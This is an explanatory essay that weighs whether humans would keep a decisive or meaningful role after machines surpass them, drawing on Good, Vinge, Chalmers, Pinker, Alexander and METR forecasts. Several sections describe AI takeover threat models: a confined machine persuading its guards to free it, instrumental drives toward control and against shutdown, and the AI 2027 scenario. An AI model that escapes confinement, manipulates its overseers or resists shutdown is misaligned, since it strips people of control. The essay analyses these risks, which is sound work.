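# Whether humans keep a meaningful role after a technological singularity

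## What the singularity is and which human roles are at stake

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machines smarter than people drive change faster than people can foresee or direct. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, traces the word to the computing pioneer John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled their conversation about accelerating technical progress, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's own version requires minds greater than human ones and builds on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965.

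### Good's argument and Vinge's forecast

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good did not state the next step, which is that a better designer than people should be able to improve on the first such machine, because people designed it. Its successor would be an even better designer, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

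The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can keep control of it. An online collection, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, quotes the sentence without that condition, which makes it read like a promise. Good did want the machine built. His abstract opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist within the twentieth century.

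Vinge kept the idea of runaway machine intelligence but dropped most of the reassurance. The abstract of his essay predicts that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly after, "the human era will be ended". Later in the essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open.

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up", along with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge called work on networks and human-computer links intelligence amplification, and he thought it was very likely an easier route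 than pure AI because the human brain already contains answers to the hardest design problems. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and he saw artificial limbs wired to nerves as an early step towards direct links with the brain.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building AI, but he ended up doubting it. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, a tendency that a mind built from scratch might lack.

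Vinge thought the human era would end even though people would build the machines, because Good's machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not think that confinement would work. If the machine thought a million times faster than its masters, then over some years of its own time it would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also did not trust rules of obedience built into the machine. Rules strict enough for safety would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and human competition would favour the rival. He expected the same competition to defeat any ban on such machines.

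Vinge was less certain than the abstract sounds. In his essay, he allows that the singularity may never happen, for instance if brains are vastly more powerful than computer hardware can become. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his writings, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He also thought that people, as the ones who start the singularity, have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", even if nobody can be sure which conditions are right.

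### Two claims that usually travel together

Writers now mostly say superintelligence where Good said ultraintelligent machine, and mean an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. An intelligence explosion is still a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each generation advancing faster or further than the last. Good's docility is close to what is now called alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had come closer to that idea. He wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

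The popular belief about the singularity combines two claims, one from each sentence of Vinge's abstract. The overtaking claim is that machines will surpass human intelligence within decades. The displacement claim is that people will then lose any decisive role, meaning a position in which their choices change how large matters turn out.

The overtaking claim can be true while the displacement claim is false. When a town council wants a bridge, the engineers outthink the councillors on anything to do with bridges, and no councillor can check their calculations. The council still decides whether to build, where, and at what cost, and if it votes no, there is no bridge. If a machine that outthinks everyone in town on every subject replaced the engineers, and the vote stayed binding, the council would still make those decisions.

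That shows only that it is possible. It assumes that the machine carries out the vote, which Vinge doubted, and that the councillors understand the choice well enough to do more than repeat the machine's advice.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined the same arrangement for the whole world and guessed that it would arrive in 1978. Machines would tackle the most difficult problems of science, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". People would still give the robots their orders, and the United Nations would control the one great machine, which Good called an oracle. But he also expected the machines to make political and economic suggestions, and joked that these would work provided they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". If the United Nations always took the advice, it would have formal control, but the machines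 would in effect make the decisions.

Alan Turing, Good's wartime colleague in codebreaking, had already separated the two claims. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing supposes that people might keep more intelligent machines "subservient", perhaps by cutting their power at important moments. Even then, he thought, people should "feel greatly humbled". The displacement claim could also be true on its own, if people gave up their authority to machines no cleverer than themselves.

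Distinguishing these claims helps in interpreting the announcements of 2026, when several technology executives said the singularity was under way. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several of them. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of its "foothills". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that it had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", and notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold.

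Some of the disagreement is over what "singularity" means. The Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, uses it to mean that AI speeds up science and technology until people find it hard to keep up. This is weaker than Vinge's definition, in which superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity and without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches". Neither Clark's announcement nor Altman's amounts to the displacement claim. In the December interview, Altman asked for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, because he wants people to "be in control of the future".

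### Five roles, and two ways for a role to matter

The human roles at stake include worker, owner, decision-maker, participant joined to machines, and person whose life matters for its own sake. People could lose one of these roles and keep another.

A worker supplies labour or thought that somebody else needs. Good wrote in 1959 that after the explosion "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". Vinge expected truly productive work to pass to an ever smaller elite as the singularity approached. Clark is more hopeful. In his lecture, he imagined one human scientist leading hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). The world has about ten million researchers, and he thought a billion virtual ones were possible, or roughly a hundred for each human researcher. Workers would then remain as managers, for as long as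 managing requires a human.

An owner does not have to contribute anything. A retired shareholder lives on what other people and their machines produce, and in principle everyone could live that way on what machines produce. But owners are vulnerable because their property rights hold only as long as courts and governments honour them. Vinge cites a remark by the engineer and nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

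Deciders set the aims or hold a veto. They include voters, ministers, Good's United Nations, and whoever controls Turing's power switch. For this role, it matters which people the displacement claim is about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists takeover by misaligned AI and takeover by the people who control superintelligence as separate dangers. If a small group used obedient machines to seize power, the displacement claim would be false of that group but true of nearly everyone else.

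Humans might also remain participants by joining with machines and changing to keep up with them, which takes Vinge's idea of amplification further. According to Kahn, the futurist Ray Kurzweil made this idea central to his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted that people would merge with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Kahn adds that Altman and Elon Musk have both talked of merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. If people did merge with machines, "the human era" might end without anyone being pushed aside, because the superhuman minds would be former humans. It is unclear how much of the human would be left, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown without limit could have for the person it once was.

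People can hold the last role without contributing anything or having any power, as newborns do. Vinge hoped that people who stayed unaltered would receive "benign treatment", and he recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in the rule, because it is so hard to say what the superior party would gain.

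A role is decisive if large outcomes depend on it. A meaningful role is an activity or standing that people have good reason to value, whether or not it is decisive. Singing in a choir and looking after a dying friend are both meaningful, though neither changes the course of history. A role can also be decisive but give the person in it little reason to value it, such as having to hold down a switch all day to keep a national power grid running.

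Deciders have a decisive role by definition, if their decisions take effect. Owners have one when ownership brings control as well as income, and workers have one when they can stop something important by walking out. A person whose life simply matters may have a meaningful role without a decisive one. Vinge gives a harder example in his best case, where he suggests that the unaltered people might even receive "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". They would have no decisive role even if they believed they did, and it is not obvious whether this comfortable mistake would also undermine the meaning of their lives.

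Nobody can observe a world with superintelligence yet, so each kind of evidence answers only part of the question. Philosophical argument can show which extra premises lead from the overtaking claim to the displacement claim. Forecasts and surveys record what informed people expect, and can eventually be checked against what happens. The histories of chess and Go show what people did after machines beat them, though a game, unlike a power station, exists for its players. Mathematicians and AI researchers can describe the work left to them in 2026, while machines are still improving. Experiments can measure whether a human supervisor improves or worsens the results of current machines, and whether people prefer to deal with a person. Economic models derive wages and owners' income from stated assumptions, and are only as good as those assumptions. Political theory bears on whether institutions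 would keep heeding people they no longer needed. Whether a life without needed work is worth living is partly a question of value, which measurement can inform but not settle.

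## The argument that greater intelligence ends human dominance

The usual case for the displacement claim begins with animals. People are weaker than gorillas and slower than horses, but they decide where both may live, and the natural explanation is that people are cleverer. If machines become cleverer than people, it seems that machines will decide where people live. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

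1. Humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines will become far more intelligent than humans.
3. Machines that far ahead would be able to take control from humans, as humans took it from other animals.
4. At least one such machine would use that ability.
5. Nobody would stop it.
6. Therefore machines will come to dominate humans.

Short versions of the argument omit the steps between the second line, which is only the claim that AI will overtake human intelligence, and the conclusion. Someone can accept that claim and still reject any of the three premises that follow it.

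### From human-level machines to superintelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the most careful defence of the overtaking claim. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

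Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, or lack of interest.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first step. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which lets him set aside whether the machine would be conscious.

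The second step depends on whether the method used to make the first AI is what Chalmers calls "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to get geniuses. Emulating a brain more accurately would not make the emulation more intelligent either. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

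The third step is Good's argument about machines that design better machines. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designers. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines still improve for ever, but they never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first designers.

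Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he answers that the returns might well increase. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example proves very little. It comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is no guide to the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. He also objects that greater intelligence does not guarantee greater design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were, he says, more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

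Thorstad expects improvement to slow down because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but they needed more people and money to do it, because their research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that handing the research to machines would not prevent the slowdown, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

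He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's work can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole program runs at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories also take time to build, no matter who designs them.

His last piece of evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every 400 points on the Elo scale multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a steady climb in points is an exponential climb in odds. Chalmers had already noted the general problem that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it does not.

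Thorstad's argument is strongest against the most dramatic forecasts. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad criticises, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. At 2 per cent growth a year, the same gain would take almost 350 years. But machines that improve slowly will also pass the human level if they keep improving, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of possible intelligence.

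The speed of the jump to superintelligence matters more for the later premises. Bostrom expected a single project to gain a decisive lead because he thought the jump would probably be quick, taking between minutes and years. If it takes decades, rival projects have time to catch up, and people have time to learn what the machines do and to react.

### Whether intelligence is one ladder

Chalmers's definitions assume that machines can be more or less intelligent overall. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected that assumption in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He compared it to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans on the top rung. He argued that a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla can't be ranked by intelligence, because each has different abilities. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do.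 Kelly thinks engineers face the same trade-offs as evolution, so a machine that does everything will do none of it as well as a specialist. He expected many strange new kinds of mind, some better than people at particular things, but no single machine better at everything.

The psychologist Steven Pinker holds a similar view. In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and stood by his claim that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. He described an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He accused the pessimists of treating intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an all-knowing machine.

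Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered in October that he needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason for it to do so just below the human level. An earlier disagreement with Pinker gives his view some support. In 2022, they discussed simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that bigger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sums, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

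Alexander also disputes the point about animals. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. He cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats, in primates and across animal species. He thinks AI systems show it too, because the generations of models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training in each skill.

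That is good evidence that abilities have risen together so far, but it does not show that they must continue to, and Chalmers had allowed for this. Instead of "intelligence", his argument can use one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that program better still. It also needs the abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war, to rise with that one. If they do not, a superb programmer might still be able to build a separate system that has them. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how strong these links are, but he thinks the link to science is more plausible than the link to happiness.

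Kelly's objection is therefore weaker than it first seems. It counts against the idea of a machine that is better than people at everything, but a machine would not need to be that capable to take control. People, for example, decide whether a forest is cut down even though squirrels are better at finding acorns in it.

### Gorillas, and the step from intelligence to power

The best-known version of the animal comparison is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would come to depend on superintelligent machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem and asks how gorillas now feel about their ancestors having accidentally created the lineage that led to humans.

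The gorilla comparison is weakest at the word "accidentally", because gorillas did not design humans. They never chose what humans would want, tested early versions, or discarded the ones that frightened them. People can do all of this with machines, and Bostrom concedes in his preface that "we get to build the stuff".

The value of that advantage depends on how well the builders can control what they build. Chalmers notes that they might set the machine's goals directly if they write its program by hand. With learning or artificial evolution, they can only influence the result by rewarding some behaviour and selecting for it. That leaves people in a much better position than the gorillas' ancestors, but unable to specify exactly what they will get.

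Intelligence alone may also not explain human dominance. Humans with much the same brains as today's lived for tens of thousands of years as scattered hunters, and dominated very little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this point by distinguishing intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people owe their power to accumulated knowledge and tools, and on this view AI is one more tool that adds to it. The relevant comparison would then be between AI and people equipped with AI.

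Among people, greater intelligence does not reliably bring greater power. Physicists built the first atomic bombs, but politicians and generals chose the targets, and few of them could have followed the physicists' calculations.

A defender of the argument can reply that the gap between a physicist and a general is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mouse. Machines can also acquire humanity's accumulated knowledge, since their makers train them on much of what people have written. But to take control, a machine would have to obtain money, equipment, access to computers, or people willing to do what it suggests, however intelligent it was.

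Kelly also criticizes what he calls "thinkism", the belief that more thinking is all that progress requires. A machine could read every paper on ageing and still not know how cells age, because somebody has to run the experiments, and the biological processes they study take time. This is a strong reason to doubt that a superintelligence could cure cancer in an afternoon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could gain control over people, because persuading officials or breaking into computers doesn't depend on slow biological experiments.

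Thorstad thinks that defenders of the argument have not shown that abilities such as hacking, earning money and gaining influence would together cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably final. He points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause one. But the argument does not need to show that an existential catastrophe would happen, because people could lose their dominant position and all stay alive.

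### Whether a machine would want control

A machine capable of taking over might still have no reason to. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is distinct from motivation. Intelligence finds the means to a goal, but the goal has to come from elsewhere. In humans, both came from natural selection, which is a competition, so people naturally assume that an intelligent being will be ambitious, but an engineered machine does not share that evolutionary history. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made much the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019).

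Pinker has kept to this view through the 2026 dispute. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) introduces a November podcast interview with him, and one of the questions for the interview was whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Elsewhere, Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In an online discussion, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, commenters who admired his books complained that he had misunderstood the other side.

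The argument draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals will usually help a system whatever its final goal is. Take a machine whose only goal is to keep a river from flooding a town. Even without ambition, it will do better with more pumps, and better still if it controls the dams upstream. It will also do better if nobody switches it off during a storm or changes its goal.

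Bostrom combines this idea with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker could accept that thesis, since it is close to his distinction between intelligence and wanting. The two sides disagree instead about how far an ordinary goal would push a machine to seek power.

A machine built to protect a town from floods has a reason to seek more pumps, but it could ask the town council for them. Seizing the dams would be risky, and once the town is safe enough, there is little left to gain. Instrumental convergence therefore gives a machine a reason to seek some control, but showing that it would seek total control requires a further argument. That argument is easier to make for machines whose goals have no natural stopping point, and for machines that expect people to interfere.

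Chalmers considers a machine that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He thinks humans could not expect to survive in the long run if such a machine controlled the world. It could displace them without hating them, because they use land and energy that could go to laboratories.

Some people go further than Pinker and hold that a machine has no purposes of its own and only responds when someone asks it something. Chalmers agrees that people might build systems like that, and he thinks they would be safer, at least in responsible hands. But he thinks that sooner or later someone would also build machines with goals. AI companies now sell agents, which take an objective from a user and then plan and carry out the steps. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar reason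 for expecting superintelligence to be goal-oriented. The leading companies say that they want AI able to do anything a person can do, and much of what people do is pursue goals.

The defence that machines want nothing is becoming less useful, because a goal that people give a machine can cause the same trouble as a goal of its own, as with the flood machine, which got its goal from the town.

Chalmers also considers a more hopeful possibility. David Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values, whereas Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, then an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it, and the resulting machines would be benign. Chalmers leans towards Hume. Even if Kant was right, a moral superintelligence might treat people well but still take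 control, because it might decide that it would govern better than they do.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge thought that no one could confine a machine much cleverer than its guards, and Chalmers nearly agrees. He imagines a "leakproof singularity", in which people build superintelligence inside a simulated world and only observe it. But observing it already lets information out, and the observers can choose to release it. A superintelligence that could talk to them could offer cures for their diseases, and if it knew enough about human psychology, it could work out exactly what to say to persuade them. Chalmers concludes that if such a system wants to leave, it almost certainly will.

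He is more optimistic about the early stages. People could study weaker systems in isolation before building stronger ones. They could also give the first machines a strong aversion to creating successors, so that each new generation requires a human decision. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and does not claim it is foolproof.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Chalmers cites, thinks it matters more that machines obey the law than that they share human values. People rely on law in the same way to live with strangers. Chalmers replies that a machine much more powerful than people, with quite different values, would have little reason to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

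Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a superintelligent AI outwitting the people who control it. They see control as a familiar engineering problem for which methods already exist: audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and permissions that let a system access only what its job requires. None of these requires the supervisor to be more intelligent than the system. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking on them, which would leave people with both a decisive role and jobs.

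The argument that humans can keep control by limiting an AI system's permissions is strongest where someone has a reason to keep those permissions narrow. A bank that gives an AI system unlimited access to its accounts will soon regret it, and other banks will notice. The argument is weaker where a system with broad permissions outperforms its competitors for years before anything goes wrong, because cautious firms then lose business and cautious armies fall behind. Owners would keep widening the system's permissions, so it would not have to break out of its limits.

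Pinker and Alexander have debated the same question. Robbins (2026), in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, summarises Pinker as saying that the machines' need for human-made chips and human-generated electricity protects people, and Alexander as expecting people to hand chip-making and power generation over to the machines. The protection lasts as long as people run the factories and power stations. In the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with its own factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes that ending as an example of what he finds hard to believe.

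People could also refuse to build such machines. Chalmers thinks that choices like this, by humans or by the machines, are the most likely obstacles to a singularity. But when he raised the idea with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then build the machines first. He also notes that other machines might keep a powerful one in check. That could stop any single machine from taking over, though it would be odd to call this human dominance, since it would depend on machines restraining each other.

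### Where the weight falls

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that some machine would use its power to take control. Objections to the claim that machines will overtake humans mostly concern how fast and how evenly machines will improve. The premise that they would be able to take control is plausible if the gap in intelligence is large enough, though nobody knows how large that is. Stopping a machine that has both the ability and the aim to take control looks nearly hopeless, so most of the prevention has to come earlier, from what machines aim at and what their owners let them access. Neither follows from how intelligent the machines are, and the comparison with gorillas offers no guidance on them, because gorillas had no say in what humans aimed at or had access to.

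If every premise holds, machines will dominate humans. The argument does not establish when, and on Chalmers's own timescale it could take centuries. It also leaves open what happens to people afterwards. Chalmers sees four possibilities: extinction, isolation from the machines, living beside them as inferiors, and integration, in which people enhance or upload themselves until they are superintelligent too. He thinks inferiority would threaten "to greatly diminish the significance of our lives", and he prefers integration.

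Even if one of the premises is false, people may not remain in charge. Perfectly obedient machines could give all the power to the few people who command them. Institutions might also slowly stop responding to people they no longer need, even if no machine has the goal of ruling.

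## Forecasts and surveys of when machines overtake people and what follows

Chalmers allowed that human-level AI could take centuries to arrive. Most people who now talk about a singularity expect it within decades, and some expect it next year. Researchers have been predicting dates for machines to overtake people since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to give some idea of how far to trust the newer predictions.

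### The record so far

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985, computers could play good chess but could not drive a van across town or hold a conversation. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had made a narrower forecast, that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

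Good's guess that the world would be run on the advice of one great machine by 1978 was also wrong. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000. That was wrong too, but forecasts made with that much uncertainty will sometimes fail even when the reasoning is sound.

Vinge made two forecasts. His abstract predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. No machine was generally superhuman that year. A defender could reply that the means already existed in the chips and training methods, and that people only had to use more of them. That may turn out to be right, but this reading makes the forecast very hard to disprove. His other forecast, of a date between 2005 and 2030, has four years left.

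Kurzweil predicts that a machine will reach human-level intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity will follow in 2045. He has held to both dates since *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and has publicly bet money that by 2029 a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The 2029 date looked eccentric at the time, but several forecasters now expect machines to overtake people sooner.

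All the old forecasts that have clearly failed gave dates that were too early. That is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than it looks, because people remember the bold predictions that failed and forget the experts who were sure that computers would never play chess well.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a more useful test because it gave numbers for how fast particular measures would rise. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, what the scenario expected to take twelve months takes about eighteen. The scenario has AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, and at the slower pace that would happen between late 2027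 and the middle of 2029. The forecast was again too early, but by about a year rather than half a century.

### Extending a trend line

Many current forecasts start from a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

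METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can, and usually takes an average of the successful times. Each model then gets six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple way to write such a curve is

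chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 3 hours, so asking for more reliability shortens the horizon a good deal.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so the horizon is not a measure of how long it can work unattended. The success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

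METR's original estimate was that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks and got 196 days for the long run, and only 89 days for models released since 2024. If the doubling continues, the date at which models reach any given length of task follows from a short formula:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

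The logarithm counts how many doublings remain. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 puts the present length at 12 hours. A target of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, is 167 times that length, and log₂ of 167 is about 7.38. At 89 days a doubling, 7.38 doublings take 657 days, so models would reach the target in November 2027. The table also gives dates for a task of one working month, and for two slower rates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the middle of the three rates, a doubling about every four months, for the original plot.

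| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 122 days | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The doubling time matters most, because the wait is directly proportional to it. Errors in the starting and target task lengths matter less. A target of 4,000 hours instead of 2,000 would add only one doubling, or three months at the fast rate. The starting length is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are about 3.6 doublings apart, or almost eleven months at the fast rate and almost two years at the slow one.

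Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecasts for software much too conservative. A rise from 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months would mean a doubling every two months, but she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and can only guess how long a person would need for many of them.

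METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, so the trend is hardest to check in the range the forecasts depend on.

An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By the formula, that is about 1.2 doublings, or three and a half months at the fast rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

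Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so some of the early progress was easier than it looked. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, which gives more support to extending the trend from 12 hours, at least as far as task difficulty is concerned.

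### What the trend line leaves out

The formula needs a target task length, and nobody knows what length amounts to overtaking people. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) could not say what task length would let a company replace its programmers, or even whether any finite length would. They also report deep disagreement about whether the doublings will speed up as models improve. In August they came to prefer a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

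METR notes that its tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. People start them with as little context as a new employee. Most jobs involve other people and context from earlier work, and success is harder to define. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

How much this matters depends on whether AI's performance on messy work only lags its performance on tests or is also improving more slowly. The technologist Ramez Naam thinks it is also improving more slowly. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI improves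 as fast on real work as on the tests, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about fifteen months at 89 days a doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the delay will grow with it.

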